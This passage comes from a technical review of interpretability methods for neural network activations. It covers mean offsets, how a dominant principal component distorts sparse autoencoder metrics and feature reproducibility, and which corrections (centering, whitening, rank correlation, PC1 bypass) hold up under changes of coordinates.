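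For language models, they used a readout called the J-lens. It multiplies an activation by the average effect that small changes to it have on the final layer, then scores every word in the vocabulary. They recorded the rank of a word that the text should bring to mind, such as the unstated intermediate answer to a two-step question. The table gives the median rank, averaged over six sets of tests, where lower is better:

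| Origin | Whole activation | Tangent part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 22.0 | 19.7 | 311 |
| Dataset mean | 61.0 | 20.1 | 1,163 |
| Fitted apex | 29.0 | 23.7 | 524 |

Mackey and colleagues conclude that zero mildly outperforms the alternatives, but for the tangent part, the gap between zero and the mean is only 0.4 ranks. That gap is too small to interpret, because their results include two different scores, 22.0 and 23.9, for the whole activation measured from zero.

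Zero has a clear advantage as the origin for the whole activation, but the readout method biases the comparison toward it. The J-lens is linear up to the final normalization, so subtracting the mean from an activation removes the same vector from the readout for every text. This vector is the mean's contribution to the word scores. The model's real predictions include this contribution, and the lens has no bias term to restore it. A lower score after centering therefore shows that the mean affects predictions, but it doesn't show that zero is the origin for concepts.

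The mean is arguably the best origin for separating linear content from everything else. The remainder's rank is 58 times that of the tangent part when measured from the mean, compared with 22 times from the apex and 16 times from zero. The remainder also becomes even less informative after centering, so the constant offset it contains when measured from zero isn't the only reason it seems uninformative. At least in this model, then, their main finding that most of the interpretable content lies in the tangent part doesn't depend on using zero as the origin.

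#### Changing the inner product

The split between the tangent part and the remainder also depends on which vectors count as orthogonal. Whitening the activations worsened the tangent part's rank from 19.4 to 24.2 and improved the remainder's from 279 to 87, making the two harder to tell apart. This is only weak evidence against whitening, because Mackey and colleagues estimated the covariance of a 3,072-dimensional space from just 3,200 activations per layer and chose the stabilizing constant that most improved the remainder among those they tried.

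Mackey and colleagues also tried the Fisher metric, which measures a small change to an activation by how much it changes the model's next-word probabilities. Unlike Euclidean length, this measure doesn't depend on the coordinates used to write the activations. When they calculated the metric separately at each activation, the tangent part had a rank of 18.4 and the remainder 165. With a single metric averaged over many texts, the ranks were 28 and 3,410. The tangent part was far more informative under both the Fisher and Euclidean metrics, though the size of the gap varied a lot. They ran these comparisons, like the comparison of origins, only on LLaMA-3.2 3B.

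### The model can use the offset

Centering treats the mean as a nuisance. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, presents evidence that the model uses it to decide when the hidden units of its MLPs switch on. Such a unit, or gate, computes $w \cdot x + c$ from a normalized activation $x$ and responds strongly only if the result is positive. If $m$ is the average of $x$ over many texts, then

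$$w \cdot x + c = w \cdot (x - m) + (w \cdot m + c).$$

This is the same equation as for moving a probe's origin. The last bracket is the unit's resting level, which is its input when $x$ is average. In layer 10 of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the median of $w \cdot m$ is −1.23, while the median of the bias $c$ is −0.02. The mean activation, not the unit's own bias, therefore keeps a typical unit off by default. The median unit in Phi-2 is active at 7.6% of positions.

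The equation holds by definition, so it can't show that the mean has a function. Tuomi also found a rank correlation of about 0.95 between a unit's resting level and how often it is active, but warned that this is nearly automatic. After he shuffled the resting levels among the units, the correlation was still 0.87 to 0.93.

The experiments that change the model are more convincing. In the residual stream before layer 10, Tuomi removed each activation's component along the mean direction. This raised the share of unit activations above 0.5 from about 1% to nearly 10%. Removing equally large components along a random direction raised it by only 0.15 percentage points. Doubling the component along the mean made the units less active. None of these changes had an effect in an untrained copy of the model.

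Tuomi tested whether only the size of the component matters by moving it to another direction instead of deleting it. Moving it to a random direction activated almost as many units as deleting it did. Moving it to the mean direction of layer 18, which has a cosine of 0.94 with the mean direction of layer 10, changed almost nothing.

Changing the size of the component had similar effects in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The resting levels followed the same pattern in six of eight other models. The two exceptions were OPT models, in which a learned LayerNorm bias almost exactly cancels the mean's effect on the units.

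As Tuomi notes, none of this rules out mean-centering for comparing activations. But explaining why a unit is off requires adding back the constant $w \cdot m$, without which a typical unit would appear to be active about half the time. Deleting the mean direction inside the model is much more drastic than centering, because it changes the thresholds of thousands of units at once. The experiments also don't show that zero is the correct origin for concepts, since the equation works for any reference point as long as the constant changes with it.

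Tuomi also found that the mean depends on the text. In Phi-2, the means of two halves of the same collection of prose had cosines of 0.94 to 0.99. The cosine was 0.76 to 0.84 between prose and code, and close to zero between prose and a single repeated token. If two means are equally long and have a cosine of 0.8, subtracting the prose mean from activations on code leaves an offset 63% as long as the original. The code samples would still look alike for reasons unrelated to any concept. The reference texts should therefore resemble the texts under study in everything but the concept. If they were all honest statements, for example, subtracting their mean would remove honesty along with the offset.

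## Do sparse autoencoders inherit the distortion?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that approximates each activation $h$ by a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. An encoder gives every direction $d_i$ a strength $z_i$, and a decoder adds up the directions in those proportions:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W(h-b)+c)\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i z_i\,d_i.$$

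ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. Training adjusts the directions, the matrix $W$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$. Each direction and its row of $W$ together form a feature.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions without labels. If a few directions at a time reconstruct almost every activation, and many of them respond to something recognizable, that looks like strong support for treating activations as sparse sums of concepts. Researchers usually report how much of the variance in activations the SAE explains and how much worse the model's predictions get when they delete a feature. SAEs do very well on both measures. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for GPT-2 explain 99.6% of the variance, and deleting just one feature can raise perplexity by 17%.

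However, good reconstruction alone doesn't establish sparse structure. In a forum post, stefanhex reports that K-means, which replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed set of typical activations, explains 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

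### The mean offset can leave features dead

Like the MLP units in Phi-2, a feature with encoder weights $w$ receives a constant input $w \cdot \mu$ from the mean activation $\mu$. If this input is very negative at the start of training, when $b$ and $c$ are zero, no token can activate the feature. It then receives no gradient, so its own weights can't improve. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated the share of features that start out dead in this way:

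$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt V}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $V$ is the total variance, and 4.26 is the value for a test on 100,000 tokens. When activations have similar lengths, the average cosine between them is about $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$. An average cosine of 0.5 implies almost no dead features, while 0.99 implies that a third are dead. More features are dead because they never rank among the $k$ that stay active.

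Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that started out dead in this way. Setting $b$ to the center of the activations before training removes the problem. In ESM3, a protein model, a dictionary of 8,192 features captured 127 known biological concepts with this change, up from 73. The language models were less affected, and Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on all of them.

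Delisle and Tan subtracted the dataset mean before training, so the offset can't explain their results. The distortion they found comes from unequal variance.

### Ten models, several runs each

The experiments used TopK SAEs trained on ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The activations came from the middle layer of each model as it processed five million tokens of Wikipedia text, in passages of at most 128 tokens. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and at most 64 features could be active at once. Most models had five SAEs, which differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the training data.

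If features are concepts that the model uses, separate training runs of a sparse autoencoder should find the same ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes disagreement between runs as a challenge to the hope of finding one canonical set of features. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs on part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025).

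Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some feature in another run. EleutherAI had chosen the same threshold because it excludes over 99% of the features whose match depends on whether one compares encoder or decoder weights. Random directions in the smallest model have cosines of about 0.04, so chance matches are very unlikely.

To measure a feature's importance, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, set that feature's strength to zero, and recorded how much the prediction loss rose.

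### How PC1 hides reconstruction error

Massive activations, which early layers write at a few tokens, can put nearly all the variance along PC1. Suppose PC1 holds a share $w$ of the variance. The reconstruction error has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and their squared lengths add up. If $U$ is the unexplained share of the variance, then

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

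An SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, because errors there would be so costly. With $U_{\text{PC1}} \approx 0$,

$$\frac{U_{\text{rest}}}{U_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}.$$

Delisle and Tan call this ratio the dominance factor. If PC1 holds 97% of the variance, the factor is about 33, so a dictionary that explains 99% of the total leaves a third of everything outside PC1 unexplained. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the nine models where they checked it. These are six of them:

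| Model | PC1 share | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

Qwen's dictionary is the best of the nine by the usual score, and Gemma-2-9B's is the worst. But Qwen's is the worst outside PC1, where its error is about 890 times the reported 0.04%.

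This matters only if the activations outside PC1 contain the concepts, and they seem to. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on the activations to predict sentiment, news topic and emotion. The classifiers averaged 38% to 40% accuracy with PC1 alone and 79% to 86% with the full activations. Removing PC1 changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The dictionaries do capture structure outside PC1. Choosing the 64 principal components other than PC1 that best fit each token left 47% of the remaining variance in Qwen unexplained, compared with 32% for the SAE on the same data. In GPT-2 the figures were 36% and 14%. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because it chooses its 64 directions from four times as many candidates.

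### Why the most important features recur least

Delisle and Tan found that 47% to 63% of all features in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models recurred in another run, but only 4% to 13% of the 50 most important ones did. One would expect important features to recur most reliably, since the model and data should determine them most strongly.

The reason is that an SAE can build one dominant direction out of many different features. Suppose PC1 is $(1,0,0)$ and an activation is $(a,0,0)$, with $a$ positive. One run might learn the features

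$$(0.1,\ 0.995,\ 0) \quad\text{and}\quad (0.1,\ -0.995,\ 0).$$

Suppose one run learns the features $(0.1, 0.995, 0)$ and $(0.1, -0.995, 0)$. With a strength of $5a$ each, they add up to $(a,0,0)$, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might learn $(0.1, 0, 0.995)$ and $(0.1, 0, -0.995)$, which work equally well. Each feature from the first run has a cosine of only 0.01 with either feature from the second. TopK limits how many features are active but not their strengths, so it gives no advantage to either these solutions or a single feature along PC1.

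Deleting both features in such a pair makes the reconstruction zero and gives a squared error of $a^2$. Deleting only one gives a squared error of $25a^2$, because the other's second coordinate no longer cancels. Each feature therefore looks extremely important, mostly because deleting it alone adds a large error in a direction unrelated to PC1.

Real dictionaries fit this account. Delisle and Tan sorted features by the squared cosine between their direction and PC1, which is 0.01 in the example. Features below about 0.01 recurred at the normal rate. Features with intermediate values, which they call tiles, almost never recurred (0% to 2.6%). Each dictionary had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, but these accounted for up to 66 times more of the total importance than their number would suggest. Half of the dictionaries had no features above 0.6, but where such features existed,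 they recurred in every run. Two such features from different runs will match almost by definition, since both lie close to PC1.

They also deleted only the part of each top feature's contribution that lies outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This did 88% to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole feature in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, and 71% as much in Llama-3.1-8B.

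Part of the result depends on deleting features by setting their strength to zero. One can instead replace an active feature's strength with another positive value it takes elsewhere. When features were ranked this way, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any other correction. Only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B, so setting strengths to zero isn't the only cause of the problem.

### Penalizing large strengths

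In the example, the pair needs a total strength of $10a$, while one feature along PC1 needs only $a$. A penalty on the sum of the strengths should therefore make runs agree. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the TopK objective for GPT-2, and the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

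However, the penalty didn't reduce PC1 to a single feature. The number of features with intermediate alignment rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but most of them now recurred across runs. The simple example explains why the penalty makes runs agree, but not which solution they agree on. The penalty can also be harmful. In another GPT-2 experiment, which also clipped large gradients, it left a typical dictionary with only 53 active features.

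SAEs that use ReLU with a penalty on strengths instead of TopK show the same pattern, with 95% to 100% of the top 50 recurring in all eight models tested. This helps explain why Paulo and Belrose found TopK dictionaries less reproducible than ReLU ones, even at equal sparsity.

### Removing PC1 and adding it back

Delisle and Tan propose a fix that leaves the SAE's objective alone, which they call PC1 bypass:

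1. Compute PC1 from the centered activations.
2. Subtract each activation's component along PC1, and train the SAE on what remains.
3. Add the component and the mean back to the reconstruction before passing it to the language model.

The last step is necessary because models depend on PC1. Replacing the component with its average raised Qwen's prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

| Model | All features shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared, with bypass | Reduction in error outside PC1 |
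|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 99.5% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% | 73% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62% | 4% | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 87% | 93.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 92% | 94.5% | 0.8% |

Reconstruction probably improves because the SAE no longer uses features to represent PC1. Without the bypass, about 63 of the 64 features active on tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen had directions at least slightly aligned with PC1. The bypass stores one extra number per token, but most of the gain remained when the limit was reduced to 63 features. With the bypass, replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstruction also harmed its predictions 44% less. In the eight other models compared this way, the harm fell by 0.6% to 11%.

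Retraining isn't always necessary. Leaving PC1-aligned features out of an existing dictionary's importance ranking raised top-50 sharing to between 77.5% and 96%. The exclusion removes features already known not to recur, so higher sharing alone is weak evidence that the new ranking is better.

Delisle and Tan got independent evidence from a steering test, in which they edited five features chosen from the top 50 to make a model prefer "are" to "is", or the reverse. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. It worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases respectively with the filtered ranking, and in 7%, 38% and 2% with the bypass. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked in 64% to 65% of cases whichever ranking they used.

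Other tests gave mixed results. After the bypass, language models described the top features more accurately for GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but less accurately for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The performance of classifiers that used the 20 most informative features for each task changed by less than one percentage point on average. These classifiers selected features by their relation to the task, so the misleading importance ranking didn't affect them.

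### When PC1 does not dominate

The table shows no inversion in the Gemma models. Their PC1 shares are the lowest of the ten, and their tiles account for much less of the total importance. The problem also disappears at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 features recur without any fix.

Excluding the first token ends PC1's dominance in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen-2.5-7B. It also helps in GPT-2, where leaving the first token out when ranking features, without retraining, raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70%. In Llama, the remedy depends on the special start token. Without that token, PC1 still held 91% of the variance after Delisle and Tan excluded the first position.

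Text length also matters, because short texts contain proportionally more first tokens. A published Pythia-160M dictionary explained 97.6% of the variance on passages of 128 tokens but 88.1% on passages of 2,049 tokens. Outside PC1, its error barely changed (19.4% on the short passages and 17.8% on the long ones). The dominance factors in the main experiments, which used short passages, may therefore be larger than those for dictionaries trained and tested on long texts.

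### Published dictionaries

Many research groups use published dictionaries instead of training their own. Delisle and Tan compared error outside PC1 with total error in several of them. The median ratio was 1.02 to 1.05 for Llama Scope, Google's Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, so the usual score is nearly right for a typical dictionary in these three collections. The median was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope.

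Much of the difference comes from how the developers prepared the activations. OpenAI subtracts the average coordinate from each activation and scales the result to a fixed length, so a spike cannot make one token's activation much longer than the rest. For one GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio was 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 after this normalization. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude start and end tokens.

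Qwen Scope's training data excluded activations of extreme length, but the cutoff was not published. When Delisle and Tan removed activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median, which excluded about 0.8% of tokens, the ratios in the early and middle layers fell from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. Qwen Scope therefore reconstructs ordinary tokens much better than its unfiltered score outside PC1 suggests. But its features are unreliable on the excluded tokens, because it never trained on such activations.

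Centering is less consistent. Simon and colleagues note that Anthropic's early SAEs started with $b$ at the mean, while later ones omitted this step.

### Dense features and the rest of the dictionary

Some SAE features respond to more than a tenth of all tokens, even though SAEs are meant to find features that are rarely active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reports that these dense features tend to form pairs with nearly opposite directions. Feature activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs such a pair to represent both directions along a line. In Gemma Scope, one pair reconstructs most of PC1, with a cosine above 0.75. This fits Delisle and Tan's Gemma-2-2B dictionary, which contains two features closely aligned with PC1.

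Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also removed the directions that the dense features span and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned very few dense features, so the original dense features reflect something in the activations. This is compatible with the instability of tiles, because PC1 is a real property of the activations but the set of tiles that builds it depends on the run.

Tiles explain only a small part of the disagreement between runs. With the bypass, 44% to 68% of all features recur, about the same as before. Many of the others may reflect real structure that each run divides up differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable features span similar subspaces across runs even when no individual feature recurs. They also found that stable features carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction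 and prediction. This is compatible with the inversion, which affects only the top of the ranking. Across all features, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation (0.11 to 0.19) between importance and recurrence.

Some dictionaries agree better than these figures suggest. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that larger SAEs learn the most common features first and then add rarer ones. It tested dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models. Many features of the small SAEs appeared in all the larger ones, and SAEs trained on different data shared the features that were common in both datasets. Embedding models usually represent a whole text with a single vector, so a few extreme tokens may distort their dictionaries less.

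## Which corrections can be trusted?

Every correction removes or rescales part of the activations, whether that part is a distortion or the concept under study. Choosing one therefore means making an assumption about where the concept lies:

| Correction | What it removes | What it assumes | What it can destroy or create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | The mean offset | The reference texts differ from the studied texts only in the concept | Leaves unequal variance in place |
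| Standardization | The offset, and differences in variance between coordinates | Outliers lie along single coordinates | Shrinks a concept that lies along a high-variance coordinate, and magnifies coordinates that hold mostly noise |
| Removing top principal components | The offset and the few directions of greatest variance | The concept lies elsewhere | Can delete the concept |
| Rank correlation | The size of extreme values | Outliers lie along single coordinates | Discards real differences in size, and leaves any offset spread over many coordinates |
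| Dropping outlier tokens | Massive activations | The concept does not depend on those tokens | Leaves outlier dimensions in place |
| Whitening | All unequal variance and correlation | Every direction matters equally, and the covariance estimate is accurate | Makes most unrelated directions nearly orthogonal |
| PC1 bypass | One dominant direction, added back after reconstruction | A single direction causes the problem | Leaves the dictionary unable to describe anything along PC1 |

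"Whitening" also covers several operations that can give different results. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five whitening and related transforms on image data. Some helped explanation methods find the relevant pixels much more than others did.

### Removing components and tokens

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) introduced the standard method for removing top components. The method subtracts the mean of all word vectors from each vector, computes the principal components, and removes each vector's projection onto the first $D$. As a rule of thumb, $D$ is about $d/100$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, so vectors with 300 coordinates lose three components.

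Mu and Viswanath argue that the top components contain little meaning, partly because a word's position along the first two closely tracks how common the word is. Removing the top components raised the correlation between word-vector cosines and human similarity ratings by an average of 1.0 point for word2vec and 2.4 points for GloVe over seven datasets, although GloVe's correlation fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on one of them. Accuracy on analogies rose by only 0.4 points. Mu and Viswanath attribute this small gain to the analogy test itself, which subtracts word vectors and so already cancels part of the top components.

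The rule of thumb does not work reliably for transformers. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing only the first component from RoBERTa gave better agreement with human ratings than removing seven. In GPT-2's last layer, removing components did not help much, however many were removed.

The data used to compute the components also matters. Mu and Viswanath computed theirs from the whole vocabulary. If researchers instead use a dataset that is half French and half English, PC1 may represent language, and the correction would then remove the concept they want to study, so components computed from general text are safer.

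Dropping tokens with extreme activations is a narrower correction. It helps with massive activations but not with outlier dimensions. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) show in *From Attention to Activation* that the two problems are separate. They trained a small GPT-2 with a modified attention formula that lets a head attend to nothing. The first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, but the outlier dimensions remained.

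### Standardization and rank correlation depend on the coordinates

Standardization, which centers each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation, gave the best agreement with human similarity ratings in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests. But it treats informative and uninformative variance alike. For example, if a concept is +3 or −3 in one coordinate, and 99 other coordinates vary independently with variance 1, then sharing the concept adds $9/108$, or 0.083, to the cosine of two texts before standardization and only 0.01 after it.

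Rank correlation needs no dataset statistics. It replaces each value in a vector with its rank among that vector's coordinates, then correlates the ranks of two vectors. The largest coordinate gets the same rank whether its value is 4 or 100. One coordinate can therefore contribute at most about $3/d$ to the correlation, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.

Replacing activation values with ranks doesn't remove an offset spread over many coordinates. If the coordinates' means have a standard deviation of 3 and each coordinate varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1, the means largely determine the ranks. Two unrelated activations then have a rank correlation of about 0.89.

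Both methods also assume that each outlier occupies one coordinate. Take the earlier example in which one coordinate is +100 or −100 and 999 others have variance 1. A rotation can spread the value of 100 evenly, as +3.16 in half of the coordinates and −3.16 in the other half. No distance or angle changes, but the corrections now behave differently. These are the typical similarities of two unrelated vectors whose large values have the same sign:

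| Measure | Original coordinates | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cosine after standardization | 0.001 | 0.91 |
| Rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| Cosine after removing PC1 | 0 | 0 |

Standardization has no effect after the rotation because all coordinates have the same variance. The rogue dimension is now a direction spread across coordinates, so principal components can still isolate it, but methods that work on one coordinate at a time can't.

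### Why outliers align with coordinates

These two methods work on real transformers because outliers tend to occupy single coordinates. The architecture alone does not explain this, so researchers at Anthropic looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters.

Alignment with the coordinate axes was measured by kurtosis, calculated over the coordinates of one activation. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. If the axes have no special role, it should be about 3, as for a Gaussian distribution. The model's activations had far higher kurtosis, but a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3.

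Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike didn't remove the outliers. The researchers then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, and it performed as well as the original. Kurtosis in the residual stream was about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers used. By elimination, the researchers suspected the Adam optimizer.

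Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, so rotating the weights just rotates the training trajectory. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. If the first gradient is $(3, 4)$, Adam's first step has the direction $(1, 1)$. In coordinates rotated so that the same gradient is $(5, 0)$, the step follows the gradient exactly. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating a network's parameters, training it and undoing the rotation gives the same model as training without the rotation under gradient descent, but a different one under Adam.

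Kaul and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 models with different optimizers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which both rescale each weight's step, but about 3 with gradient descent. The model trained with gradient descent also made the worst predictions, so it might have lacked outliers because it was undertrained. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam rescales them, to get activations like those from gradient descent while keeping Adam's speed. It removed the outliers without harming performance. Undertraining can't explain that result, so it is strong evidence that Adam causes the alignment.

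Activations with a kurtosis of 3 can still be anisotropic, because a random rotation produces that kurtosis without changing the variance along any principal component. *S2D* (2026) cites the disappearance of outliers under rotation as confirmation that models don't need them. That goes too far, because the same dominant direction may still be there, spread over many coordinates.

Alignment may also be weaker in models trained with other optimizers. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes Muon, which rescales a whole matrix of gradients along its singular directions instead of one weight at a time, so rotating the gradient matrix rotates the update in the same way. Moonshot pretrained its model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. But developers who use Muon typically still use Adam for embeddings and biases, so some alignment could remain.

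The evidence from fine-tuning is mixed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and no real difference on the other two. Before using standardization or rank correlation on a new model, researchers should compare its activation kurtosis before and after a random rotation.

### When rank correlation beats cosine

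*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 ways of measuring similarity on 19 encoders, models that turn a text into a single vector. The encoders included BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and several models trained specifically for comparing texts. On seven datasets, the paper correlated each measure's scores with labels for whether two sentences are similar, whether they are paraphrases, or whether one implies the other.

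He called an encoder crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. By this definition, nine were crowded and ten well spread:

| | Crowded encoders | Well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with labels, cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the best alternative measure | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Change in cosine's score after removing ten top components | +0.093 | −0.014 |

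Rank correlation alone gained 0.053 on the crowded encoders, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best of many measures afterwards. Measures based on absolute differences also did well. In the example with a coordinate of ±100, two vectors with opposite signs in that coordinate differ by 200 there. The coordinate contributes about 15% of the sum of their absolute differences but 95% of the sum of squared differences.

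The share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted the gain with a rank correlation of 0.86 across encoders. On the linear scale, the correlation with the gain was 0.94 for the share along PC1 and 0.95 for the coordinate share. This similarity is expected if the dominant directions mostly lie along coordinates.

Training usually determines which encoders are crowded, but exceptions help separate the effects of training and geometry. E5-Mistral is crowded even though it was trained for cosine comparisons, and multilingual BERT is well spread even though it wasn't. In both cases, the best measure depended on the geometry.

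Parupudi also tested the cause by deleting the top ten principal components. This reduced the advantage of the alternative measures on crowded encoders by 87%, compared with 10% when he deleted ten random directions. Losing ten dimensions therefore doesn't by itself explain the drop, but the deleted components may also have contained other information.

The figures also imply that removing components works better than rank correlation on crowded encoders, because it improved cosine's score by more than switching to ranks did. But removing them slightly lowered the scores of the well-spread encoders, whose top components apparently carry some meaning. The study compares whole texts, so it offers no direct evidence about which correction works best for the directions of individual concepts.

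### Uneven variance can be useful

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, found evidence against the idea that equalizing variance restores a natural state that training has spoiled. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks, adding a term to the training objective that pushed the activations toward equal or unequal variance.

Making variance less equal improved performance in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, and the average gain over all 27 was about 0.4 points. Some of this gain may come from tuning extra settings for this method but not for the ordinary models. But making variance more equal, closer to isotropy, tended to lower performance, which extra tuning wouldn't explain.

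An older penalty on the average cosine between activations changed the mean but left isotropy scores at only 0.004 to 0.007 out of 1.

Unequal variance helps partly because it lets a model separate classes. If a model places positive and negative reviews in two distant clusters, its activations must vary more along the line between the clusters than along other directions. Making all variances equal would move the clusters closer together.

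Outlier dimensions can hold most of the information a task needs. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, then tried to solve each task with a single threshold on the coordinate of greatest variance. Average accuracy with this method was 79.7% in GPT-2, compared with 81.9% for the full model, but only 69.4% in BERT, compared with 83.6%.

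Removing high-variance coordinates from this GPT-2 by default could therefore delete much of the evidence for the concept. The models had been fine-tuned on these tasks, so the same may not hold for concepts in an ordinary pretrained model.

None of this makes raw cosine similarity a better measure, because a dominant direction can help the model and still make every other concept hard to detect with cosine similarity.

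### Which changes of coordinates should a claim survive?

Yao and colleagues propose a more general test. Researchers should state which changes of coordinates they think leave the representation the same, and their claim should hold under all of those changes. For example, anyone who considers a rotated copy of the activations to be the same representation can't base a claim on the value of coordinate 1415.

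Their audit sorts common measurements by the changes that they survive:

| Permitted changes | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any affine map, which combines an invertible matrix with a shift | The rank of centered activations (the number of dimensions they span), and whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotations, shifts and rescaling everything by one factor | Also cosine and orthogonality between directions, and the participation ratio |
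| Rotations and shifts only | Also norms, distances and the strength of a steering vector |

Each row permits a narrower set of changes than the last, so more measurements stay the same under them. For instance, three activations on a straight line stay on a line under any affine map. But the matrix that changed the cosine of two concept directions from 0.71 to 0 is also an affine map, so orthogonality is meaningful only if that matrix doesn't count as a redescription.

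Steering strength also requires a fixed unit of length. If all activations became twice as long and the later layers compensated, a given steering vector would have half its former effect. Yao and colleagues point out that two common steering methods scale their vectors differently, so "strength 2" means a different displacement in each.

Standardized cosines and rank correlations would need a still narrower row, because they survive a reordering of the coordinates but not a rotation. Cosines after whitening are the opposite case. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, an invertible matrix $A$ turns two difference vectors $x$ and $y$ into $Ax$ and $Ay$, and $\Sigma$ into $A\Sigma A^\top$. Then

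$$(Ax)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} (Ay) = x^\top \Sigma^{-1} y,$$

so the whitened cosine survives every affine map. It can still be uninformative, since whitening makes most unrelated directions nearly orthogonal. Passing the test shows that a quantity is well defined, but doesn't make it evidence for a concept.

#### Queries and keys

A claim about what a model computes has to hold under any change of coordinates that the architecture allows and that leaves all of the model's predictions the same. Researchers therefore can't always choose which changes to permit.

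Attention is the main example, because it uses queries and keys only through their dot products. Suppose two keys are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are orthogonal, and a query is $(2, 1)$. The dot products are 3 and 1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 3, the keys become $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.8, but their dot products with the new query $(2/3, 1)$ are still 3 and 1. The model computes the same function, although the angle between the keys has fallen from 90° to about 37°.

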